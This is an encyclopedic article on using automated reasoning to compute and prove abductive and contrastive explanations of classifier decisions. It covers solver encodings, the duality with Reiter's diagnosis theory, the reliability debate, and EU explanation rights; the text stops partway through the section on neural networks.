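# Automated reasoning for explainable AI: producing and checking logical explanations of model decisions

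## What a logical explanation of a decision is

Automated reasoning for explainable AI is a branch of computer science that uses logic to explain the decisions of machine learning models and to prove the explanations correct. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. Most of the models studied are classifiers, which take a list of facts about a case and return one of a fixed set of decisions, such as approving or refusing a loan. Each kind of fact, such as income or credit history, is called a feature, and a case with a value for every feature is called an instance.

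Developers usually judge a classifier by its predictive accuracy, the share of cases it gets right on data held back from training. Accuracy summarizes many cases, so it is little help to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a particular loan. Inspecting the model often does not reveal the reason either. A neural network, for example, reaches its decision through a long chain of weighted sums that mean nothing to a human reader, and such a model is called opaque, or a black box. Explainable AI (XAI) aims to give people reasons they can follow for these models' decisions. Its most popular tools, including SHAP, sample or approximate the model and do not prove anything about it.

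The logical approach uses an automated reasoner, or solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. If the constraints describe a model exactly, the solver can answer a question about every possible input, including inputs that no dataset contains. The resulting explanation is a set of facts about the case that is enough to fix the decision, whatever the other facts are.

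### Where the idea came from

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) traces research on explanation in AI to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. These programs, such as the medical system MYCIN, stored specialists' rules of thumb. During the same period, logicians were working on abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would account for it. For example, a mechanic who hears grinding and suspects worn brake pads is using abduction. In its logical form, abduction takes a background theory and an observation, and looks for hypotheses that are consistent with the theory and, together with it, entail the observation.

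Little of this touched machine learning until fairly recently. In *Automated Reasoning for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bonacina (2017) proposed explainable AI to the automated reasoning community as a "grand challenge". Most machine learning offered prediction without explanation, which Bonacina thought made no sense in terms of scientific method. Showing users how the machine worked would not be enough, since it might only flood them with raw data. The paper is short and contains no method, but in it Bonacina asks whether automated reasoning could help define what an explanation is, and whether a program could derive explanations by inference.

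Two groups soon supplied a definition independently. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) observed that any yes/no classifier, however it works inside, computes a logical function, because it assigns a yes or a no to each combination of feature values. Their own models computed a probability and compared it with a threshold. They compiled each model into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that returns the same decision on every input, and read explanations off the diagram. A "PI-explanation" (for prime implicant, a term from logic) was a minimal set of features that, once fixed, lets all the others vary without changing the decision.

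One of their case studies used a classifier that predicted the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes, with 91.0% accuracy. For one correctly classified Republican, the shortest explanations each contained nine votes, which guaranteed the classification however the member voted on the other seven. Decisions usually have more than one explanation, and this one had 30. No possible voting record had an explanation shorter than nine votes.

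Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same notion through abduction. They objected that a compiled diagram can grow exponentially with the model and that the compilation worked only for Bayesian networks. Their method writes the model as a set of constraints and queries a solver, so it applies to any model that can be written this way. They tried it on neural networks. Their work appeared at a conference in early 2019, and their term, "abductive explanation", has since become the more common one. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, prefers "sufficient reason".

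### The two definitions

Suppose a lender's model approves an application if and only if the applicant has a stable income and also has either a good credit history or both collateral and low debt:

$$\text{approve} = \text{income} \wedge (\text{history} \vee (\text{collateral} \wedge \text{low debt}))$$

The four features come from Arenas's talk *From Explanations to Queries* (2025), except that the talk's model uses collateral in place of history. Four yes/no features allow 16 possible applicants, and the rule approves five. The model is small enough for a reader to check everything by hand, without a solver.

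An abductive explanation of a decision is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed. Here, the applicant has all four advantages and the model approves the loan. Income and history are enough to guarantee approval, whatever the applicant's collateral and debt. Neither can be dropped from this set, since an applicant with a good history but no income could be refused, as could one with an income but neither history nor collateral. Income, collateral and low debt are also enough, and again none can be dropped. The approval therefore has two abductive explanations, {income, history} and {income, collateral, low debt}.

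In symbols, let $F$ be the set of features, $v$ the instance, and $\kappa$ the function that the model computes. A set $X \subseteq F$ is sufficient for the decision if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

A set of features $X$ is sufficient if every input that agrees with the instance on $X$ gets the same decision. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because the inputs that agree with the instance on the larger set also agree with it on the original one. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is therefore enough to check that removing any single feature leaves a set that is not sufficient, without examining every subset.

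An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any of its members leaves a set that no longer guarantees the decision. A subset-minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. {income, collateral, low debt} is subset-minimal with three members, even though {income, history} also guarantees the decision with two. Finding a smallest explanation is generally much harder computationally than finding a subset-minimal one.

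The second definition concerns a different question. People often want to know why one thing happened and not another, and Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, gave that question a logical form. A contrastive explanation is a set of features, again with none to spare, such that changing only those features can change the decision. The condition on a set $Y \subseteq F$ is

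$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in F \setminus Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v)$$

For a contrastive explanation $Y$, some input differs from the instance only on $Y$ and gets a different decision. The approved applicant has three contrastive explanations: {income}, {history, collateral} and {history, low debt}. Losing the income is enough to change the decision. Losing the good history alone is not, because collateral and low debt still secure approval, so the applicant must also lose one of those.

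Contrastive explanations are probably more useful to someone the model turns down. Suppose an applicant has a stable income and low debt but a poor history and no collateral. The only abductive explanation of the refusal is {history, collateral}, the two shortcomings that together guarantee it. The contrastive explanations are {history} and {collateral}, so fixing either one would be enough for approval. The word "can" in the definition needs care when features take more than two values. If income is a sum of money, a contrastive explanation {income} means that some other income would change the decision, but it doesn't give the figure. Marques-Silva (2026) warns in *Trustable Explainable AI* that contrastive explanations may differ from the "counterfactual explanations" that some papers equate them with.

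Both definitions start from one instance but range over all inputs, and both concern only the decision, not the model's confidence in it. For example, an admissions classifier in the paper by Shih and colleagues admits any student to whom it gives a probability of at least 0.50. It gives 0.9971 to a student with work experience, good grades, a pass in the entrance exam and no earlier application. Work experience and good grades form an abductive explanation of that decision. A student who has both but failed the exam and had applied before gets 0.9057. The classifier still admits this student, so the explanation holds despite the lower probability.

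*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) calls the term "abduction" a misuse, arguing that abduction in general is not tied to single data points. Marques-Silva answered by translating these explanations into the terms of logic-based abduction. The model is the background theory, each statement "this feature keeps its value" is a hypothesis, and the decision is the observation. Any set of hypotheses that entails the decision is a sufficient set, and it is always consistent because the instance satisfies all the hypotheses together. The translation is correct, so these explanations are a special case of logic-based abduction. The name can still mislead a newcomer, because a mechanic guesses at an unseen cause, whereas every fact in a loan explanation is already on the application form.

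Labbaf and colleagues' other complaint is more substantial. An explanation that fixes age and cholesterol at one patient's exact values covers almost no other patient, and it cannot express a relation between the two, such as a cholesterol limit that falls with age. They compute formulas over several features instead. On a small neural network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, abductive explanations fixed about eight features on average. The formulas fixed none at a single value, but they were long, averaging 51 inequalities. Exhaustive simplification reduced that to about six, but it took roughly eight seconds per patient, compared with 0.04 seconds for the unsimplified formula, and ran out of time on the two other networks they tried.

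### What a solver does

The 16 loan applicants and the 65,536 possible voting records can all be listed, but a hundred yes/no features give too many inputs to list. A solver can search for a counterexample instead. To test whether income and history are sufficient, we give the solver the lender's rule and three further constraints: income is "yes", history is "yes", and the decision is "refuse". The solver establishes that these cannot all hold, which proves that no applicant with income and history is refused. Without the constraint on history, the solver finds a solution, such as an applicant with an income but no history or collateral, which shows that income alone is not enough.

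Most of this work uses one of three types of solver. A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula over yes/no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. SMT, satisfiability modulo theories, extends this to formulas whose symbols have a fixed meaning, such as inequalities between numbers. Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes the usual design, in which a SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not" while specialised theory solvers handle areas such as arithmetic. MILP, mixed integer linear programming, comes from industrial planning. A MILP solver works with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. It normally searches for the solution that minimises or maximises some quantity, but explanations often require only knowing whether any solution exists. The weighted sums inside a neural network are easy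 to write in this form.

A toy model from the 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues takes two integers and returns 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) it returns 1, and each of the two numbers is an abductive explanation by itself, since one positive number rules out the answer 2. Sampling could not prove this, because there are infinitely many integers, but arithmetic reasoning can prove it from the inequalities in a line or two.

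All three problems are hard in the worst case. SAT solvers, however, perform much better in practice than the theory would suggest. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around the year 2000 that made them orders of magnitude faster. Marques-Silva, who helped bring about that progress, complains that machine learning researchers too often mistake worst-case hardness for practical impossibility. His complaint is fair, but it does not hold for every model. His own 2026 overview reports "no observable improvements" in computing plain abductive explanations for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019.

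### How each kind of explanation determines the other

The abductive explanations of the loan decision can be worked out from the contrastive ones, and vice versa, without going back to the model. Overturning the approval requires changing at least one fact in every set that guarantees it. The two such sets are {income, history} and {income, collateral, low debt}. Income is in both, so changing it breaks both. If income stays the same, history must change to break the first set, and either collateral or low debt must change to break the second. The contrastive explanations are therefore {income}, {history, collateral} and {history, low debt}.

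A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The table shows which features each pair of explanations shares, and every pair shares at least one.

| | {income} | {history, collateral} | {history, low debt} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {income, history} | income | history | history |
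| {income, collateral, low debt} | income | collateral | low debt |

The abductive explanations can also be derived from the contrastive ones. A set that hits all three contrastive explanations must contain income. To hit the other two, it must also contain either history or both collateral and low debt. The two minimal sets, income with history and income with collateral and low debt, are the abductive explanations.

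A set of features is sufficient for a decision exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. Suppose that a set $X$ shares no feature with some contrastive explanation $Y$. Some input differs from the instance only on $Y$ and gets another decision. That input agrees with the instance on all of $X$, so $X$ is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose that $X$ is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with the instance on $X$ but gets another decision. The features on which it differs all lie outside $X$ and include a contrastive explanation, which $X$ does not hit. The abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. Similarly, the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations. If $Y$ hits every abductive explanation, the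 features outside $Y$ contain none, so they do not guarantee the decision, and some change to the features in $Y$ alters it.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved this for machine learning models in 2020, in a few lines that rely on earlier work by Reiter. Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) is about finding the broken parts of a device from a description of how it should behave. Its main example is a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, the circuit gets both output digits wrong. Reiter called a set of components a conflict set if the observation shows that they cannot all be working, and defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observation. The circuit has two minimal conflict sets, {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}, and three diagnoses, {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. Replacing X1 with income, X2 with history,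 and A2 and O1 with collateral and low debt gives the explanations of the loan.

Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. He noted that de Kleer and Williams had independently reached the same characterisation, though without a formal framework. To apply the theorem to classifiers rather than circuits, one replaces "this component works" with "this feature keeps its value", and the faulty reading with the supposition that the model decided otherwise. An abductive explanation is then a minimal conflict set, and a contrastive explanation is a diagnosis. Because of this correspondence, researchers could list explanations using diagnosis algorithms developed over decades. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) analyse a university rejection with the same pattern of two and three sets, in which a failed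 interview corresponds to income and a failed essay to history. They call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons".

### Relevant features

A decision can have dozens of abductive explanations, as the voting example showed, and a person who sees only one does not learn which features the others contain. This matters when a feature is sensitive. For example, a lender may have to show that an applicant's age played no part in a refusal. One explanation that leaves out age is not enough to show this, because another may include it.

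Huang and colleagues therefore define a feature as relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation, and as necessary if it occurs in all of them. Because of the hitting-set relation, the relevant features are also those that occur in at least one contrastive explanation, so either kind of explanation can be used to identify them. In the loan example, all four features are relevant, but only income is necessary. A necessary feature is easy to recognise because changing it alone can change the decision, so it forms a contrastive explanation by itself. Some decisions have no necessary feature. For example, if a model outputs yes whenever at least two of three conditions hold, and all three hold, any two conditions form an abductive explanation, and no condition appears in every pair.

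Testing whether a feature is necessary takes one solver call, which checks whether all the other features together are sufficient. Testing whether it is relevant is harder for many kinds of model, because it requires finding an explanation that contains the feature or proving that none exists.

Relevance is also a property of a single decision, not of the model as a whole. For example, the model approves an applicant with a stable income and a good history but high debt and no collateral, and {income, history} is now the only abductive explanation. Collateral and debt are irrelevant to this approval, although the same model relies on both when an applicant has no credit history. A lender who proves that age is irrelevant to one refusal has therefore not shown that it is irrelevant to the next applicant's decision. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025)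 introduced a separate notion, usefulness, for whether a feature matters to a model's behaviour in general, which does not depend on any particular input.

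## What a proof about a model adds to a record of accuracy

Suppose a bank's credit model correctly classified 95% of the past borrowers in its test set. The model refuses a new applicant, and a solver proves that the applicant's postcode alone is an abductive explanation of the refusal. This means the model refuses everyone who applies from that postcode, whatever their income, debts or repayment history.

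Someone defending the refusal might make any of three claims. The first is that the applicant would not have repaid. The test supports this only on average, because about one prediction in 20 is wrong and the applicant can't tell from that figure whether this is one of them. The second is that the model would refuse every possible applicant with this postcode, which the solver has proved. The third is that a postcode is a good reason to refuse a loan. Neither the test nor the proof supports this, and judging it takes knowledge of lending, the neighbourhood and the law.

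A model can refuse everyone in the postcode and still be accurate overall. Suppose the test covered 10,000 borrowers, 100 of them lived in the postcode, and 60 of those 100 defaulted. Refusing all 100 is wrong for 40 people, which accounts for only 0.4 percentage points of the model's 5% error. An analyst would notice the refusals only if they thought to check that postcode, and even then would learn only about those 100 people.

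The explanation also makes the test results more useful. Because the model refuses everyone the explanation covers, its accuracy within that group is the share who defaulted, which is 60%. That is probably a better guide to this applicant's case than 95%. It is not conclusive, because a decision with several explanations puts the applicant in several groups, each with its own rate.

The postcode may not be a good reason. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that seemingly neutral data can act as a proxy for race or gender in a credit score. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive also requires lenders to assess applicants on relevant information about their income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and a postcode alone hardly fits that description.

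Researchers who favour logical explanations often present them as a basis for trust. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, describe two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank approves one and refuses the other, but gives both the same reasons, their age range and income range. A sufficient set of features rules this out, because two applicants who match it must get the same decision. Ignatiev (2020), in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, argues that explanations are "trustable" if they are provably correct for all inputs. This claim is fair for explanations but does not extend to models, since the model in the postcode case does not deserve trust even though its explanation can be trusted completely.

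### Certain about the model, a guess about the world

Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, traces the difference to two kinds of inference. Training a model is induction, in which a program generalises from a finite set of examples, and a new case can always contradict the generalisation. Computing an explanation is deduction, whose conclusions are certain if the premises are true. The premises here are constraints that describe the model exactly, so the explanation is certain to be true of the model. Iser argues that it is still only a hypothesis about the world, which new observations may refute.

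For example, a toy model in Ignatiev's paper sorts animals into seven classes using seven decision trees, each of which tests one feature and scores one class. The model picks the class with the highest score. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and one abductive explanation consists of six facts: the animal has a backbone and a tail, and it has no feathers, milk, fins or legs. Venom is not among them, although it is the only feature the reptile tree tests. The model reaches "reptile" by elimination, because with the six facts fixed, every other class scores below −0.053, while the reptile class scores about −0.044 even for an animal without venom.

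The explanation is certainly true of the model but false as a claim about animals. *Ichthyophis*, a burrowing amphibian from Asia, has a backbone and a short tail, and the adults have no legs or fins. The model would wrongly classify it as a reptile. This error shows that what the model learned is false, but the proof is still correct because it is only about the model.

Iser concludes that agreement with background knowledge tests the model, not the explanation. When a heuristic explainer gives an implausible reason, either the explainer or the model may be at fault, but if the explanation is exact, the implausibility must come from the model. This depends on encoding the model as constraints that, for every input and output, have a solution exactly when the model returns that output for that input. A modern solver can produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program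 can check, but the certificate covers only the reasoning from the constraints. Iser therefore wants developers to verify the encoding separately, with proofs and consistency tests.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because background knowledge can also be wrong. Iser's own proposal allows for this, since scientists would train a model, deduce explanations from it, and test the surprising ones by experiment. Some of those explanations would turn out to be discoveries, and the experiments would produce new data for the next model.

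An explanation that leaves out an important feature is stronger evidence of a problem than one that contains an odd feature. The postcode explanation leaves out income and holds for every applicant in that postcode, including all the real ones, so income makes no difference there. Including an odd feature shows only that some input matching the remaining features gets a different decision. That input may be one that never occurs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. Unless the encoding excludes such inputs, the odd feature may not harm any real applicant.

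### An accurate model with bad reasons

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example of an accurate model with a bad reason. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

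The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, it would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. Testing on held-back records could not expose the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what else it had learned.

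They had found the rule in a different model, so they could only suspect that the network had learned it too. In principle, a solver could have settled the matter by searching for a patient with asthma whom the network rates as low-risk but would rate as high-risk if only the asthma were removed. For such a patient, {asthma} is a contrastive explanation of the low-risk rating. Iser recommends this kind of check, in which the developer writes an expectation as a constraint and the solver looks for a violation.

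The solver would not have identified the rule as dangerous. Doctors recognized the danger because they knew about asthma and how hospitals treat it. Bonacina wanted an explanation to include at least what could go wrong if users follow a prediction. An abductive or contrastive explanation does not include this by itself, though it can show an expert where to look.

### Whether reliability is enough

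Some philosophers think a good enough record can justify relying on a model that nobody can explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine already works this way. Doctors' causal knowledge is often fragmentary, and they prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. London thinks it matters most to test carefully whether an intervention helps. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London's warning that patients suffer when people put explanations above "careful, empirical validation".

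London also sets a high standard for explanations. Borrowing from Swartout's work on expert systems, London says that a justification grounds a recommendation in causal knowledge of the field and in the principles that experts apply. Abductive explanations fall well short of this because they would give a doctor the findings that fixed the model's output, but not the reason those findings indicate disease. London's doubts about explanation therefore apply to exact explanations as well as approximate ones.

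Durán and Jongsma reach a similar position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), using computational reliabilism. *From understanding to justifying* applies this theory to forensic evidence and argues that people have better grounds for believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if it occasionally makes mistakes. People judge reliability by indicators such as the methods, standards and metrics behind the algorithm's design, use and maintenance. Durán and Jongsma add that having grounds to believe a result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

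The pneumonia model is less of a problem for London than it first appears, because accuracy on old records is not the validation London has in mind. A trial in which the model decided who went home would have tested the intervention itself, and the deaths of asthma patients would have shown up in the results. But patients would have had to die for the trial to reveal the mistake, and a trial with few asthma patients might have missed it. The readable rule let people catch the mistake before anyone went home, but only because asthma is a familiar disease. If the model had made the same mistake about an obscure blood marker, nobody would have recognised the rule as a bad one, and only patients' outcomes could have revealed the mistake.

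The dispute therefore depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a bad reason and whether anyone can observe the outcomes. Lending poses a serious difficulty for the reliability view because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot build a record of correct refusals. The 95% in the postcode example covers only people who received loans. It is much weaker evidence about the people the bank turns away, who are the ones asking for an explanation.

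Not all of London's critics help the case for logical explanations. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports an objection by Grote and Berens that uninterpretable models are dangerous because machine learning detects correlations without causes. A proof does not remove that danger, since a proved fact about a model built on correlations is still not a causal claim. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against the charge that preferring it is a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die if doctors reject a more accurate model they cannot understand. How often people face that choice depends on how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

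*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that post hoc explanations, which a tool produces for an existing black box, can improve users' understanding and the accuracy of clinicians who work with AI, even if they only approximate the model's reasoning, as critics complain. Exact explanations avoid that complaint, but only experiments with people can show whether they bring those benefits.

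A reliabilist could accept proofs as evidence. A proof that a network never lowers a patient's predicted risk because of asthma would be a good indicator that the network is reliable, and no number of test cases could establish that the network has this property.

### What European law requires

A lender may be legally required to explain a decision, regardless of the philosophical debate. The main ruling concerns an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court asked the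 Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what this meant in practice.

The Court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22, and its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise or intelligible explanation. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

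Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them relies on certain "high-risk" AI systems listed in Annex III. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

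Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is not among the exceptions listed in the amended text that Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces. Its practical effect is less clear. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 both the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems. It also exempts most systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Since Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, a company could argue that it has no obligations under this article until December 2027, and possibly none even then for an older system.

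This may not matter much for a refused borrower, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, since the Consumer Credit Directive already requires a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of any automated processing and its effects on the decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, likewise interprets Article 86 as not applying where the GDPR's right does in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It also argues that the Court's interpretation of "meaningful" should guide the reading of Article 86.

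### Whether a logical explanation would be enough

One applicant in the earlier loan example had a stable income and low debt, but a poor credit history and no collateral. The logical explanations for the refusal can be written as a short letter: "We refuse everyone who has a poor credit history and no collateral. In your case, either a good history or collateral would have been enough for approval." The first sentence is the abductive explanation, and the second comes from the two contrastive ones.

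The letter meets much of what the Court described. It is concise and explains the effect of different data. It is also true of the model the lender used, which matters because the Court asked for the principles "actually applied". A tool that approximates the model cannot guarantee this. The letter also reveals little about the model, and Górski notes that courts have generally let companies keep source code and exact parameters secret.

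However, the letter does not list all the data the lender used. The model also took the applicant's income and debt as inputs, but the letter omits them because they were irrelevant to this refusal. The lender would have to list them separately. With a larger model, the lender might also have to send several abductive explanations to avoid leaving out relevant features, and compute the figures that a contrastive explanation lacks.

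A logical explanation also covers only the part of the procedure that someone has encoded. In the Austrian case, an agency produced the assessment and a phone company refused the contract. A proof about the agency's model would leave out what the phone company did with the result. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, and nobody can deduce that role from the model alone.

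Górski would probably reject the letter on other grounds. Górski compares a technical explanation to a judge's report of which neurons fired while deciding a case. The applicant instead needs a justification that connects the facts to legal and contractual rules. Górski mainly criticizes weights, formulas and the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. The letter is easier to follow than these because it refers only to facts on the application form, but it still doesn't explain why a poor history and a lack of collateral should lead to refusal. The lender has to supply that reason from its lending policy.

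*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) is more pessimistic. It identifies four functions of giving reasons in law and argues that explanations for the end users of AI serve only one, strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Proofs could make this worse, because a customer who hears that a computer has proved the explanation for a refusal correct may easily conclude that it has proved the refusal itself correct.

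The postcode case suggests a better use for them. "We refuse everyone from your postcode" is short, true and easy to understand, so it might well satisfy the Court. It would also give the applicant strong grounds for a complaint under the Consumer Credit Directive. BEUC wants explanations so that consumers can recognise and challenge violations of their rights.

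## Writing the model as logic

An encoding represents a model as a set of constraints. A solver's proofs about the encoding hold for the model only if the encoding is exact, meaning that it has a solution with input $I$ and output $O$ if and only if the model maps $I$ to $O$.

An inexact encoding can make an explanation too long or, worse, false. If the encoding allows an output that the model never gives for an input, the solver may find a false counterexample, and the explanation will then include facts it does not need. If the encoding rules out an output that the model does give, the solver may miss a real counterexample and wrongly conclude that some facts guarantee the decision.

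### The loan rule as clauses

SAT solvers take their constraints as clauses. A clause is a list of statements joined by "or", and a solution must satisfy every clause. Let $i$, $h$, $c$ and $d$ stand for income, good history, collateral and low debt, and let $a$ stand for approval. The lender's rule becomes five clauses:

$$(\neg a \vee i) \quad (\neg a \vee h \vee c) \quad (\neg a \vee h \vee d)$$
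$$(a \vee \neg i \vee \neg h) \quad (a \vee \neg i \vee \neg c \vee \neg d)$$

The first three clauses give the necessary conditions for approval, and the last two give sufficient conditions. To test whether {income, history} is sufficient, we add $i$, $h$ and $\neg a$. These make every literal in the fourth clause false, so there is no solution and the set is sufficient. If we add only $i$ and $\neg a$, setting $h$ and $c$ to false satisfies all five clauses, so income alone is not sufficient.

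For the applicant with all four advantages, the last two clauses match the two abductive explanations and the first three match the contrastive ones. Real models rarely come in such a convenient form. Even a short formula can become enormous when someone rewrites it directly as clauses. For example,

$$(p_1 \wedge q_1) \vee (p_2 \wedge q_2) \vee \dots \vee (p_{20} \wedge q_{20})$$

turns into $2^{20}$ clauses, more than a million, because each clause picks one letter from every pair. The usual remedy is to give each pair a name, using an extra variable $r_k$ that is true exactly when $p_k$ and $q_k$ both are. Each definition takes three clauses, and one more requires some $r_k$ to be true, which makes 61 in total. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that modern SAT solvers routinely handle millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses, so extra variables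 are usually a cheap price for a shorter formula.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. The loan rule fits a tree that tests income, then history, then collateral, then debt. Three paths end in refusal:

- no income
- income, no good history, no collateral
- income, no good history, collateral, high debt

The tree approves an applicant exactly when none of the paths to rejection applies. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) therefore encodes a tree by negating each path to the opposite decision, which gives one clause per path.

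A single tree hardly needs a solver. To check {income, history}, a program can test whether every refusing path conflicts with those two facts. The first path applies only when there is no income, and the other two only when there is no good history, so all three conflict and the set is sufficient. This check takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

### Random forests and boosted trees

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data, and predicts by majority vote. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives a small example with three trees that predict heart disease from blocked arteries, blood circulation, chest pain and weight. For a patient who has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70 kg, two trees vote yes and one votes no, so the forest predicts heart disease.

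The encoding gives each tree a variable, $t_1$, $t_2$ or $t_3$, which is true when the tree votes yes. The clauses for each tree's paths relate its variable to the features. The forest predicts yes when $t_1 + t_2 + t_3 \geq 2$, so the sum is at most 1 in any counterexample. With blocked arteries and chest pain fixed, no counterexample exists, whatever the patient's circulation and weight. Neither fact is enough alone, so together they form an abductive explanation.

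With three trees, the vote needs three clauses: $(t_1 \vee t_2)$, $(t_1 \vee t_3)$ and $(t_2 \vee t_3)$. With 101 trees, every group of 51 needs its own clause, which makes about $2 \times 10^{29}$ clauses. Extra variables solve this problem too. They can encode a running count, with one variable for "at least $j$ of the first $k$ trees vote yes", and a few thousand are enough for 101 trees.

The encoding must also break ties the same way the model does. Izza and Marques-Silva give a tie to the class that comes first in a fixed order. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) builds such a rule into the vote constraint by adding a constant of 0 or 1 for each rival class. If the encoding and the deployed software break ties differently, the proof can be wrong for inputs that produce a tie.

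Boosted trees add up numbers instead of votes. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, encode each path as an implication from its tests to the tree's output $o_1$:

$$\text{age} \geq 30 \wedge \text{income} \geq 50\text{k} \rightarrow o_1 = -1$$
$$\text{age} \geq 30 \wedge \text{income} < 50\text{k} \rightarrow o_1 = 1$$
$$25 \leq \text{age} < 30 \rightarrow o_1 = 3$$
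$$\text{age} < 25 \rightarrow o_1 = -2$$

The model returns the positive class if the sum of its trees' outputs and a constant is zero or more. Suppose the constant is zero and there is one other tree, which outputs 1.5 for people with a permanent job and −1.5 for everyone else. A 35-year-old with a permanent job and an income of 40k scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Age and job are enough to guarantee the positive class, because the total is at least −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 whatever the income. Neither is enough alone, because a 35-year-old without a permanent job could score as low as −2.5, and someone under 25 with a permanent job would score −0.5.

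An SMT solver can handle these sums directly, and the first exact explanations of boosted trees were computed with one. According to Marques-Silva, researchers have since turned to MaxSAT solvers. A MaxSAT solver must satisfy some clauses but may break others, which have weights. It searches for the solution that satisfies the greatest total weight. If the weights come from the leaf values, the solver can find the highest score a rival class could reach while the chosen facts stay fixed. If that score is too low to change the prediction, the facts are sufficient.

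Some tools, such as *ASTERYX* (2022), can train a random forest to imitate an opaque classifier and then encode the forest instead. This works for models that nobody can write as constraints, but the resulting proofs are about the forest and hold for the original classifier only where the two agree.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In many networks, each unit then applies the rectified linear function (ReLU), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A MILP solver can handle the weighted sums directly because they are linear. The ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a yes/no variable can indicate which side the sum falls on.

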